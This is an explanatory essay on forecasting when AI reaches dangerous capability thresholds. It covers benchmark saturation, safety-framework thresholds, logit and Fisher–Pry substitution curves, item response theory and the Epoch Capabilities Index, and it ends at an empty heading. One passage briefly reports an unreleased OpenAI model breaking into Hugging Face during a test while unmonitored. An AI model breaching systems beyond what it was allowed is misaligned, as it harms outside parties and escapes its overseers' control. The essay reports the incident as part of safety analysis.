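# Forecasting when AI reaches dangerous capability thresholds from benchmark scores that stop at 100%

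## Capability thresholds, benchmark scores and the need for dates

Developers of the most advanced AI models publish safety frameworks, which list abilities that would make a model dangerous and the precautions the developers plan to take once a model has them. Examples of these abilities are helping a person with little training make a known biological weapon and breaking into well-defended computer systems without human help. A capability threshold is the level of such an ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards.

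Safeguards take time to build, so developers and governments want to know in advance roughly when a model will reach a capability threshold. Benchmark scores are the most plentiful data for forecasting this. A forecaster collects the scores of successive models and extends the trend to estimate the date.

Most of these scores are percentages, which cannot pass 100%, so any upward trend must eventually flatten. Technology forecasters met the same problem when predicting how fast a new product would take over its market, and they handled it by changing the scale (the Fisher–Pry substitution model). Changing the scale can correct for this flattening, but it cannot show whether a high score on the test means that a model is dangerous.

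### Benchmarks and saturation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for testing AI models, with a rule for marking the answers. The score is usually the share of tasks that a model solves, so a model that solves 120 out of 400 scores 30%. The tasks may be exam questions, software bugs to repair or simulated networks to attack. Those in the Virology Capabilities Test concern laboratory procedures that have gone wrong. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% on this test, and expert virologists working within their own specialties averaged 22.1%, according to *AI and Biological Risk*, a Forecasting AI Futures blog post written after OpenAI released a later model, GPT-5, in August 2025.

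A score from a limited number of tasks is partly luck. For a score s on n tasks, the standard error (the typical size of the chance variation) is about √(s(1−s)/n), or 2.3 percentage points for a score of 30% on 400 tasks. Two models that score two points apart on such a test may be equally good.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near its effective ceiling that it no longer separates them. The effective ceiling is the highest score a perfect model could get, and faulty tasks can hold it below 100%. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) likewise require that the top models' scores be statistically indistinguishable and close to the ceiling. They call a benchmark stagnated if the scores are indistinguishable but well below the ceiling, because a new kind of model may raise them again. A benchmark is not necessarily saturated when models reach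 the human score, since models can outscore people and still differ measurably from one another.

Akhtar and colleagues measured saturation on 60 language benchmarks. For each benchmark, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap to get a ratio, R. They then computed an index, exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to its standard error. By this measure, nearly half of the benchmarks were saturated, older ones more often.

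That share depends a lot on their method. They replaced the number of tasks with its square root so that a few enormous benchmarks would not dominate, but this inflates the estimated noise. Suppose the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 89% on 400 tasks. The index is then about 0.90, which is in their highest band. Using all 400 tasks in the formula would give 0.12, which they class as low. They compared the two methods and found that the ranking of benchmarks hardly changes, but only 18% of benchmarks stay in the same band. They also used the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, so five models bunched at 40% would get a high index too. "Nearly half" therefore includes some benchmarks where scores have stagnated without nearing 100%.

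The speed of saturation is less open to dispute. The July 2026 Axios article *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* quotes Stanford University's annual AI Index: "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months."

### What the thresholds say

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, for each kind of danger it tracks. OpenAI says a High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical one could open unprecedented routes. The company announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, but it still applied the 2025 conditions on September 1, when it first rated a model Critical. Version 3.4 (July 8) of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for new ones. Anthropic revised the threshold for new weapons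 as recently as May, according to its change log (2026).

| Threshold | What the model can do | What the company plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, High | Give "novices" (people with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, that enables them to create known threats | Stronger security, and safeguards against misuse before outside release |
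| OpenAI, biological and chemical, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat; or, connected to equipment, complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, High | Remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale operations, by automating either whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Stronger security, plus safeguards against misuse and against the model's own misbehavior |
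| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical | Without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems that are in real use, and turn them into working attacks; or devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets from a high-level goal alone | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and deploy weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | Keep or improve its existing protections, including automatic filters on conversations and controls on access |
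| Anthropic, novel weapons | Stand in for the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier to developing new weapons with potential for catastrophic harm | Extend protections of at least that strength to more kinds of use; propose detection and response measures to policymakers |

Anthropic's footnotes define its threshold for novel weapons more precisely. The harm must be on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. The model must enable a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs to do work, from design to deployment, that would require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists if no AI models better than those of 2023 were available. For novices, OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline.

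Both companies' biological thresholds thus concern uplift, which is how much more a person can do with AI help than the same kind of person can do without it. None of the six definitions contains a test score. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it can find or build evaluations that closely follow the potential for harm. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Somebody therefore has to decide what result on what test would count, and any forecast depends on that decision.

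### Why anyone needs the date in advance

Under OpenAI's framework, a company has to stop development if it reaches a Critical threshold before working out its safeguards. Forecasting when it will reach the threshold can help the company have those safeguards ready in time.

Events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 show how little warning there can be. On August 7, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. The conclusion was based on expert assessments and on evaluations from the previous few days. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, reported that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest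 planned training run was still on hold, and a significant number of other jobs were waiting for engineers to move them into more secure environments. New monitoring took up roughly 20% of the computing power that it monitored. The large run restarted on August 28, and *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating four days later.

The threshold accounts for only part of that delay. OpenAI was also responding to a separate incident in which another of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Poor foresight contributed to that incident too. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said no monitoring was running on that model because the company had underestimated what it could do.

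Anthropic's original policy called for a safety margin, expressed as a sixfold increase in scale, between the models it tested and the point at which models become dangerous. In October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that it could not predict such a margin with confidence using its techniques, and that in one area of testing it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal at the time but said that quantitative predictions might become necessary.

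Anthropic's current threshold for AI research can be met by a forecast alone. The company counts it as met if it observes *or expects* a doubling in the pace of AI progress that AI's own contribution could plausibly explain. Anthropic declared this threshold met in a stock-market filing of November 10, 2026, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). In a report dated one day earlier, Anthropic had concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest model did not itself meet the threshold.

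Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, by signing the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. In the safety and security chapter, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted, signatories commit to dividing serious risks into tiers and estimating when they expect to have a model that goes beyond the highest tier their models have reached so far. They choose the method and may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but they must explain their reasons, assumptions and uncertainties. In a statement among the *AI Act Documents*, drafters of the chapter wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under these obligations.

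### From percentages to odds and logits

Suppose the best model scores 50% on a benchmark in January and 70% in July. A straight line through these scores rises 20 percentage points every six months, so it predicts 90% for the following January and an impossible 110% for the July after that. Capping the line at 100% does not help much, because the forecast would then have scores rising at a constant rate until they abruptly stop at 100%.

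The usual remedy is to convert the success rate to odds. If p is the success rate, written as a fraction, the odds are p/(1−p), the number of successes for each failure. Odds have no upper limit, but they fall between 0 and 1 for all success rates below one half. Taking the natural logarithm removes that asymmetry and gives the logit, ln(p/(1−p)), which runs from minus infinity to plus infinity.

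| Success rate | Odds | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | −2.20 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 99 | 4.60 |

On this scale, the nine points from 90% to 99% cover slightly more distance than the forty points from 50% to 90%. This makes sense because a model that improves from 90% to 99% has eliminated nine-tenths of its failures.

In the example, the logit rises from 0 in January to 0.85 in July. If it keeps rising by 0.85 every half-year, the odds are multiplied by 7/3 each time. Converting back with p = 1/(1+e^(−x)), where x is the logit, gives 84% for the next January, 93% for that July and 97% for the following January. A straight line in logits is an S-shaped curve in percentages, called the logistic curve, which never reaches 100%.

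Changing the scale also changes the forecast dates. The line through the percentages reaches 90% after 12 months and the line through the logits after nearly 16, a tolerable difference. But the first line reaches 99% after about 15 months and the second after about 32. Using logits keeps the forecast between 0% and 100%, though it does not establish that real scores follow the logit line.

### Two separate inferences

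Forecasting when AI will become dangerous requires two inferences. The first is from past benchmark scores to a future score, and the second is from that future score to what a person or a model could do in the world. These inferences rest on different evidence, and either can be wrong even if the other is right.

Forecasting AI Futures estimates when AI will be able to help experts develop new biological weapons. Little test data existed on that ability, so it uses the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. GPT-5's horizon at 50% success was 2 hours 17 minutes, and the figure had been doubling roughly every four months. Two doublings would bring it to about eight hours by April 2026. The horizon at 80% success had usually been a quarter as long, so it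 would reach about eight hours two doublings later, in December 2026.

Everything up to this point is extrapolation that anyone can check against later measurements. The author then judged it reasonable to think that a model able to do eight-hour expert tasks with fairly high reliability could give experts serious help with new weapons, and put the median date at late 2026. But METR's tasks are in software engineering, so even if the trend held to the month, the date for biology could be years too early or too late. The author acknowledged this weakness, calling measures of this sort "at best very weak proxies for biorisk capabilities".

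Unlike a time horizon, a percentage score has an upper limit, which Astra reached in OpenAI's assessment when it scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score has no finite logit, so it doesn't measure how far the model's ability exceeds the test. OpenAI also suspected contamination, meaning that the model might have met the material in training. The company built a replacement test from 20 more recent flaws. It also had experts direct Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, where the model found unknown vulnerabilities and chained them into working attacks. Those attacks are directly relevant to the Critical threshold as it is worded. Correctly forecasting the month in which a model would score 100% on ExploitBench would not have shown whether that model was dangerous. A forecaster would still have needed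 the results of the expert-directed attacks, or similar evidence, to judge that.

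## The Fisher–Pry substitution model

Forecasters of new products fitted straight lines to logits long before anyone scored AI models. The standard source for the method is Fisher and Pry's *A simple substitution model of technological change* (1971). It covers cases in which a new product displaces an older one that meets the same need, as synthetic detergent displaced soap. Peterka (1977), in *Macrodynamics of Technological Change*, called their work perhaps the first systematic attempt to forecast technological change with a mathematical model. Marchetti and Nakicenovic (1979), in *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model*, traced the logistic function, the S-curve used in the method, to Pierre-François Verhulst's papers of 1838 to 1847. They identified Zvi Griliches's 1957 study of hybrid corn seed as one of its first uses for technology.

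One of the uses Fisher and Pry suggested for their model was "recognizing the onset of technologically based catastrophes" (quoted in Kucharavy and De Guio, 2009, *Logistic Substitution Model and Technological Forecasting*). This use is close to the concerns of AI safety frameworks.

### Deriving the straight line

Let f be the new technology's share of the market, so that the old technology holds 1−f. Fisher and Pry assumed that the fractional growth rate of f is proportional to the share still to be taken:

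(1/f) · df/dt = 2α(1−f)

Here 2α is a constant that differs between substitutions. When f is tiny, 1−f is almost 1 and the share grows nearly exponentially at the rate 2α. At a share of 50% the growth rate is half its initial value, and at 95% it is a twentieth. Multiplying both sides by f gives the gain in percentage points, 2αf(1−f), which is small at both ends and largest in the middle, so the curve is S-shaped.

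To solve the equation, put everything that contains f on one side: df/[f(1−f)] = 2α dt. Since 1/[f(1−f)] equals 1/f + 1/(1−f), the left side integrates to ln f − ln(1−f), which is the logit of f. Call the date at which the share reaches one half t0. The logit is zero then, so

ln[f/(1−f)] = 2α(t−t0), or equivalently f/(1−f) = exp(2α(t−t0))

The logit of the share is therefore linear in time with slope 2α, so the odds grow by the same factor every year.

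Fisher and Pry measured a substitution's speed by its takeover time, the time it takes to go from 10% to 90%. The logit of 10% is −ln 9 and that of 90% is +ln 9, so the line rises by 2 ln 9, or about 4.39. Dividing by the slope, 2α, gives a takeover time of (ln 9)/α, or about 2.2/α.

To forecast with the equation, Fisher and Pry also had to assume that a new technology that has captured a few percent of the market will go on to take the rest along the same curve. But growth over those first few percent can be misleading. Marchetti and Nakicenovic observed that investment often makes a new energy source grow very fast at first, and that the slope usually drops once the source reaches 2 or 3% of the market. Natural gas tended to keep its early slope until it reached as much as 10%. For nuclear power, they had a starting point but could not yet determine a slope, so they chose a cautious figure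 of 6% of the world's energy in 2000, with 10% as a slightly more optimistic one.

They also warned that a plot of log-odds is very sensitive at the top and bottom.

### Detergent and soap

Peterka and Fleck (1978), in *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model*, reprint the takeover times and midpoints of the 17 substitutions that Fisher and Pry studied. For detergent replacing soap in the United States, the takeover time was 8.75 years and the midpoint 1951. The slope 2α is therefore 4.39/8.75, or 0.50 per year, so the odds rose by a factor of e^0.50, or about 1.65, each year. The fitted curve gives detergent 12% of the market in 1947, 27% in 1949, 73% in 1953, 88% in 1955 and 99% in early 1960.

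A forecaster in 1949 who knew only the shares for 1947 and 1949 could have used the same calculation to project forward. The logits are −2.0 and −1.0, so the line rises by 0.5 a year and reaches zero, a share of 50%, in 1951. Real sales figures scatter around the curve, so forecasters fit the line to as many years of data as they have.

The 17 takeover times range from 8.25 years, for detergent in Japan, to 58 years, for synthetic rubber and synthetic fibers. They vary widely even within one industry. In steelmaking, open-hearth furnaces took 42 years to displace the Bessemer process, and basic oxygen furnaces then displaced open-hearth furnaces in 10.5 years. This variation is a problem for Marchetti and Nakicenovic's suggestion to borrow a rate from earlier substitutions in the same system when a new technology has too little history of its own. The listed midpoint for plastic replacing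 metal in cars is 1981, ten years after the paper appeared.

Fisher and Pry plotted all 17 substitutions on one graph by measuring time as T = 2(t−t0)/(takeover time), which turns the model into f/(1−f) = 9^T. Most of the points lie close to a single curve. The main outliers come from synthetic rubber, which governments pushed hard during the Second World War. Because each substitution was scaled by its own midpoint and takeover time, the graph is evidence that the curves had similar shapes, but it does not show that anyone could have predicted their speeds.

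### Variants of the curve

Later forecasters changed the equation to allow for takeovers that are incomplete or finish more slowly, and for buyers who adopt without following others. Kwasnicki and Kwasnicka (1996) review several of these models in *Long-term diffusion factors of technological development*. In the table, a and b are constants the forecaster fits to the data (b equals 2α in the Fisher–Pry row), and F is the highest share the new technology can reach. The last column gives, for each formula, the time from 50% to 90% divided by the time from 10% to 50%.

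| Model | Formula | Second stretch ÷ first |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher–Pry | ln[f/(1−f)] = a + bt | 1.0 |
| Blackman (F = 0.95) | ln[f/(F−f)] = a + bt | 1.2 |
| Floyd (F = 1) | ln[f/(F−f)] + F/(F−f) = a + bt | 3.3 |
| Sharif–Kabir (F = 1, σ = 0.5) | ln[f/(F−f)] + σF/(F−f) = a + bt | 2.3 |
| Gompertz | f = exp(−exp(−b(t−a))) | 1.6 |
| Bass (p = 0.01, q = 0.2) | df/dt = (p + qf)(1−f) | 1.1 |

Blackman's model suits a market in which some buyers will never switch. Its curve levels off at a ceiling F, below 100%, and is symmetric around F/2 instead of 50%.

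In Floyd's model the gain is bf(1−f/F)², so it depends on the square of the remaining share. With F = 1 and the same b, the gain at a share of 90% is a tenth of the Fisher–Pry gain. Kwasnicki and Kwasnicka report that the Fisher–Pry and Blackman models overestimate future shares and that Floyd's model underestimates them. Sharif and Kabir therefore combined the Blackman and Floyd models using a weight σ, where 0 gives Blackman's model and 1 gives Floyd's.

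The Gompertz curve has no ceiling parameter here, but it is lopsided. It rises fastest at 1/e, or about 37%, and slows after that. Forecasters have often preferred it for consumer goods such as color television.

Frank Bass took a different starting point in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969), which he tested on eleven products. Some people buy a new product because others have it, and some would buy it anyway. The constant q measures imitation and p measures buying that does not depend on earlier buyers. If p is zero, the equation is the Fisher–Pry equation with q in place of 2α. If p is positive, sales can start from nothing, and the solution is

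f/(1−f) = [p/(p+q)] · (e^((p+q)t) − 1)

The logit of this share rises steeply at first and only later approaches a straight line. The textbook chapter *Product Market Forecasting using the Bass Model* gives an example with p = 0.01 and q = 0.2 per year, in which new purchases peak after 14.3 years. After two years the share is only 2.4% and the logit is rising by 0.61 a year, but this slope eventually falls to 0.21. A forecaster who extrapolated from the slope at two years would predict a takeover nearly three times too fast. The chapter also fits the model to iPhone sales up to early 2016, which gives a q about 65 times as large as p and an eventual total of about 2.1 billion phones. That total includes replacement phones, so it is larger than the number of buyers.

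All of these models have only two competitors, or a product and the people who have not bought it. Energy markets have had wood, coal, oil and gas at the same time. Marchetti and Nakicenovic extended the Fisher–Pry model to such markets as follows:

1. Fit a separate line, ln[f_i/(1−f_i)] = a_i + b_i·t, to each source i that is growing or declining steadily.
2. Take the oldest source that is still growing, j, and give it whatever the others leave: f_j = 1 − Σf_i, summed over all the other sources.
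3. As newer sources grow, f_j peaks and starts to fall. Let y_j be its logit. When the ratio of the curvature of y_j to its slope reaches a minimum, put source j on a straight line downward, starting from its slope at that moment.
4. Repeat with the next-oldest source.

They chose the switching rule in step 3 because it matched a number of past substitutions, and they applied the method to about 300 cases. In this version, a technology can rise along a logistic curve for decades and never take the whole market because a newer one arrives first, and the model cannot predict that arrival.

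### Why market shares might follow an S-curve

The most common explanation is imitation. Kwasnicki and Kwasnicka set out the assumptions, which come from the study of epidemics. The population stays constant at N people, and every pair of people meets at the same rate, m. Each time a user meets a non-user, the non-user adopts the product with the same probability, r, and nobody ever gives it up. If there are U users, mrU(N−U)Δt people adopt the product in a short time Δt. Dividing by NΔt, with f = U/N, gives the Fisher–Pry equation, df/dt = bf(1−f), where b = mrN. Growth is slow at first, when there are few users to copy, and again at the end, when few non-users are left.

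Peterka reached the same equation from the producers' side, with no imitation at all. Suppose a technology produces Q units a year, each unit sells at a price P and costs c to make, and adding one unit of yearly capacity costs I. If producers pay for expansion out of their own profits, then

I · dQ/dt = Q(P−c)

Dividing by Q gives I · d(ln Q)/dt = P−c. Write this once for the new technology and once for the old one, and subtract. The price cancels:

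I · d[ln(Q_new/Q_old)]/dt = c_old − c_new

The ratio Q_new/Q_old equals f/(1−f), so the logit of the market share rises at a constant rate of (c_old − c_new)/I, which equals 2α. Suppose a new steel process saves $30 a ton and a ton of yearly capacity costs $300. The slope is then 0.1 per year and the takeover time is about 44 years. A saving of $60 a ton would halve the takeover time.

The derivation explains why shares are more regular than total production, because a boom or slump in price affects both technologies and cancels out of the ratio between them. It also allows for growing scale. As producers gain experience, costs and investment per unit both tend to fall, and Peterka argued that the ratio of the two may stay roughly constant. Fluctuations matter little as long as the average is stable. He also assumed equal investment costs, among other things, but found that moderate differences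 in these hardly change the curve. The most important assumption is that neither technology depends permanently on outside money. Every new technology needs such money to start, so the model applies only once the technology can do without it.

The introduction to Peterka and Fleck describes weaknesses in both accounts. Fleck treated the spread of a technology as social learning, and his critical constants can be measured only after the spread has begun. Peterka's constants come from costs that an analyst could estimate beforehand, but the difference in profits has to stay steady for decades to produce a clean logistic curve. The data were also too coarse to distinguish the logistic from the more complicated curves that Peterka's general theory allows, so a good logistic fit is weak evidence for either mechanism. The researchers kept the logistic because it was simple.

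### From market share to benchmark score

When the Fisher–Pry model is applied to a benchmark, f is the share of tasks that an AI model solves instead of a market share. The table lists the other corresponding terms.

| In a market | On a benchmark | Does the assumption carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| The old technology's share, 1−f | The share of tasks failed | Only as a remainder; failures are not a competing product |
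| Total sales, which may grow or shrink | A fixed list of tasks | Yes, if nobody edits the list |
| Buyers, who switch one by one | Tasks, which go from unsolved to solved | In part; tasks do not influence each other |
| Successive years | Successive AI models | In part; new models arrive irregularly |
| A rate set by costs or contact between people | A rate set by developers' progress | No; only the scores themselves reveal it |

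The Fisher–Pry model tracks the fraction of a population that has changed state. The population is purchases in the soap market and tasks on a benchmark. Each new AI model provides another measurement of how many of those tasks AI can solve. AI models accumulate over time, as adopters do, but they don't correspond to adopters, because ten more models with the same score would leave the share of solved tasks unchanged.

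The assumption of a fixed total suits benchmarks well. The imitation argument requires a constant population, which real markets rarely have, but a 400-task benchmark has 400 tasks until its maintainers remove some. A forecaster using the Bass model has to estimate the eventual size of the market, as with the 2.1 billion iPhones, whereas the number of tasks on a benchmark is known. The comparison is weaker on how the tasks are selected. Sales figures cover most of a market, but a benchmark's designers choose its tasks, and harder tasks would have produced a later curve from the same AI models.

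Market shares also change more smoothly than benchmark scores. A market share sums up thousands of small decisions, so no single buyer moves it much. The best score on a benchmark rises when one of a few developers releases a better model, so it can stay flat for months and then jump by twenty points. A logistic curve may still describe the trend, but it would be based on far fewer independent events.

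The assumption that a substitution will run to completion is harder to defend for benchmarks than for products. A product with a few percent of the market has already shown that it can compete, and most remaining buyers have roughly the same need as the early ones. An AI model that solves 5% of a benchmark has probably solved the easiest 5%, which is little evidence that the same methods can solve the remaining tasks, or that those tasks will be solved at the same rate.

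A more basic difference is that a soap manufacturer who forecasts detergent's market share is forecasting what matters to the business, whereas a benchmark score is only indirect evidence of danger.

Finally, the model's mechanism only partly fits benchmarks. The Fisher–Pry gain, 2αf(1−f), has two factors that depend on the share, f. The factor 1−f makes sense on a benchmark, because less can be gained when fewer tasks remain unsolved. The factor f is harder to justify, because in a market it stands for users whom others copy or production whose profits fund expansion, and solved tasks play neither role. Developers do earn more from more capable models and can spend the money on training the next ones, which resembles Peterka's reinvestment. But that income depends on how useful the models are in general and hardly at all on one benchmark, and developers also raise large sums from investors,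 which Peterka's derivation excludes.

Without the factor f, the equation becomes df/dt = k(1−f), where k is a constant. This is the Bass model with no imitation. The share rises fastest at the beginning and then slows, so the curve is not S-shaped. If benchmark scores do follow an S-curve, its slow start must come from something else, such as the way difficulty varies among the tasks.

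## Why a benchmark score can follow an S-curve

The spread of difficulty among a benchmark's tasks can produce an S-curve without imitation or reinvestment. Suppose each of a benchmark's 400 tasks has a difficulty, and an AI model solves exactly the tasks whose difficulty is below its capability. The model's score is the share of tasks it solves. If a few tasks are very easy, a few are very hard and many are in between, the score climbs slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as capability rises steadily.

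For example, suppose the difficulties follow the logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped, with center 0 and scale 1. A model with capability −3 solves 19 of the 400 tasks. Raising its capability one unit at a time to +3 adds 29, 60, 92, 92, 60 and 29 tasks. The gain at each point is proportional to f(1−f), where f is the share already solved, which gives both factors of the Fisher–Pry equation. Here f is small at the start because few tasks are easy enough for a weak model to solve, so the factor f doesn't have to represent users whom others copy.

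The curve's shape depends on which tasks the designers chose. If they had spread the tasks evenly across difficulty levels, the score would rise in a straight line and stop abruptly at 100%.

### Item response theory

Real AI models fail some easy tasks and solve some hard ones, so a sharp boundary between the two is unrealistic. Item response theory replaces it with a probability. Psychometricians developed the theory for educational tests, so that they could compare students who had taken different exams. Its simplest version is the one-parameter logistic model:

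P = 1/(1+e^(−(C−D))), or equivalently logit(P) = C−D

P is the chance of success, C is the test-taker's ability and D is the task's difficulty. C is called a latent capability because analysts infer it from results on many tasks rather than observing it directly. A test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time, and one whose ability is one unit higher succeeds 73% of the time. Apart from scaling, the same formula converts the rating gap between two chess players into a chance of winning.

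In the one-parameter model, an extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7 on every task. Some tasks separate strong from weak test-takers more sharply than that, so the two-parameter model adds a discrimination, a:

logit(P) = a(C−D)

With a = 3, a test-taker one unit above the difficulty succeeds 95% of the time, and a test-taker one unit below it succeeds 5% of the time. With a = 0.5, these rates are 62% and 38%.

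The curve that converts C−D into a probability is the link function. Both models use the logistic curve, written σ.

A benchmark score is the average of P over all the tasks. Averaging many logistic curves with different midpoints gives a more gradual curve that is usually still close to logistic. If every task has a = 1 and the difficulties follow a logistic distribution with scale s, the average curve has a slope of roughly 1/√(1+s²). The slope is 1 when all tasks are equally difficult (s = 0) and a little over 0.4 when s = 2.

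### From rising capability to a straight line

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, applies the two-parameter model to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. The equation comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*:

score = σ(α(C−D))

Here C is the AI model's capability, D is the capability at which the expected score is 50%, and α is larger when the benchmark's tasks span a narrower range of difficulty. (This α is not the constant in the Fisher–Pry equation.) Ho and colleagues estimated all three from 1,324 scores of 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. Because the benchmarks overlap in the models they cover, the method can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The estimates don't use release dates or computing power.

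The scale is arbitrary, so someone has to fix two points on it. Adding the same constant to every C and D changes no predicted score, and neither does doubling every C and D while halving every α. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch updates as new results arrive, sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It now uses a Bayesian version of the method, which gives a range of plausible values for each estimate. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) reports that the change gave the index better-justified uncertainty ranges.

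Now suppose that the capability of the best model rises by r points a year, so that C = C₀ + rt. Substituting this into the equation and taking logits gives

logit(score) = α(C₀−D) + αr·t

The logit of the score therefore rises in a straight line over time, with slope αr, the benchmark's slope times the rate of progress. This is the Fisher–Pry line, and its midpoint, where the score is 50%, is the date when C reaches D.

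Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, which tests machine learning on unusual problems, with ARC-AGI, which consists of abstract puzzles. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes differ. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by 6 points a year among ordinary language models. It rose by 14 points a year after September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Multiplying either rate by a benchmark's slope gives the speed of that benchmark's S-curve.

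| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope α | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | 35 | 13 |
| Time from 10% to 90% at 6 points a year | 9.2 years | 3.5 years |
| Time from 10% to 90% at 14 points a year | 3.9 years | 1.5 years |

The same progress in AI would raise ARC-AGI scores more than twice as fast as WeirdML scores. A benchmark may saturate within months only because its tasks are similar in difficulty.

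### What bends the line

The derivation assumes that task difficulties cluster around one value. Suppose half the tasks are short exercises with difficulty 130 and half are long projects with difficulty 160, all with a = 0.3. If capability starts at 120 and rises by 10 points a year, the yearly scores are 2%, 25%, 48%, 52%, 75% and 98%. A logit line through the first two scores predicts 82% and 98% for the next two years, but the true scores are 48% and 52%. A line through those two plateau scores underestimates later progress. It puts a score of 90% more than eleven years away, when it is only a year and a half away.

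Tasks with many steps bend the line differently. If a task has n steps that each succeed independently with probability p, and one failure ruins the task, the chance of success is p^n. With 20 steps, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 12% of the tasks, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 82%. As p improves, the logit of p^n rises n(1−p)/(1−p^n) times as fast as the logit of p. This ratio is close to n when p is small and falls to 1 as p approaches 100%, so the line starts steep and flattens. For large n, the score curve approaches the lopsided Gompertz curve.

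If the logit of p rises by 1 a year in the 20-step example, the scores in successive years can be 8%, 38%, 70%, 87% and 95%. A straight line through the logits of the first two scores would reach 95% about 21 months after the second, but the scores actually take three years to get there. The effect is weaker if a model can notice and repair a failed step.

The line also bends if C stops rising at a constant rate. Ho and colleagues found a break in April 2024, after which capability rose 1.95 times as fast. In a later analysis with data going back to December 2021, Epoch AI found that the rate rose from about 8 to about 15 ECI points a year. The evidence for a break is weaker than these figures make it seem, because Ho and colleagues' procedure also reported an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in simulated data that had none.

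The trend may have changed again since. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), which is above the trend reasoning models followed before OpenAI's Astra.

A forecaster can partly tell these causes apart by comparing benchmarks. If C starts rising faster, the logit line of every benchmark steepens by the same factor at the same date, whereas a gap in difficulty affects only the benchmark that has it. Guessing also bends the line near the bottom, and faulty tasks bend it near the top.

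### The objection that the link function sets the scale

Saying that capability rises "at a constant rate" assumes that one point of C is the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026) disputes this in *General capability*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Lewis accepts that a model with higher scores is probably more capable, but argues that we cannot tell from the scores how much more. With a logistic link and α = 1, moving from 27% to 50% takes one unit of capability and moving from 50% to 88% takes two. A different link function would change the distances between models but keep them in much the same order.

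Replacing C with K = e^(C/20) keeps every AI model's rank, and the equation score = σ(α(20·ln K − D)) gives exactly the same scores as before. But if C rises by 14 points a year, K doubles about once a year. The same test results are therefore consistent with both steady and exponential progress, depending on whether one calls C or K capability.

Epoch AI describes the ECI scale as linear, so that in theory a 10-point jump should be equally "impressive" anywhere on it, and a steeper trend means faster progress. It adds that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points. Lewis argues that fitting the gap between two models to their scores on many benchmarks justifies the scale only if every benchmark has the same curve, apart from its position and steepness. He doubts that they do. Without that assumption, the method can rank models but can't measure how far apart they are.

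Lewis applies the argument to the apparent acceleration of 2024. Benchmark designers choose tasks that distinguish between the models of their day. Reasoning models arrived around the same time as many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the areas where they do best. If the mix of tests shifted toward the new models' strengths, their estimated capability would jump even if their general ability had stayed on its old trend.

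Some of the data fit this explanation. Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 onward have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. Epoch AI tested for the acceleration on four measures, which were the ECI, a combined mathematics index, METR's time horizon and WeirdML. WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, showed no acceleration. The time horizon did accelerate, but Lewis argues that it may be distorted in the same way. METR combined a set of very short software tasks with sets of longer ones, and scores began to rise faster at about the point where models had saturated the short tasks.

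Lewis calls the case far from conclusive. The newer benchmarks may really separate models more sharply, which would explain the steeper slopes. In that case, the equation accounts for the difference through α and still estimates C correctly. Refitting the index using only benchmarks older than the models they score would help. If the acceleration remained, a shift in the choice of tests would be a less likely explanation.

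### Which forecasts depend on the link function

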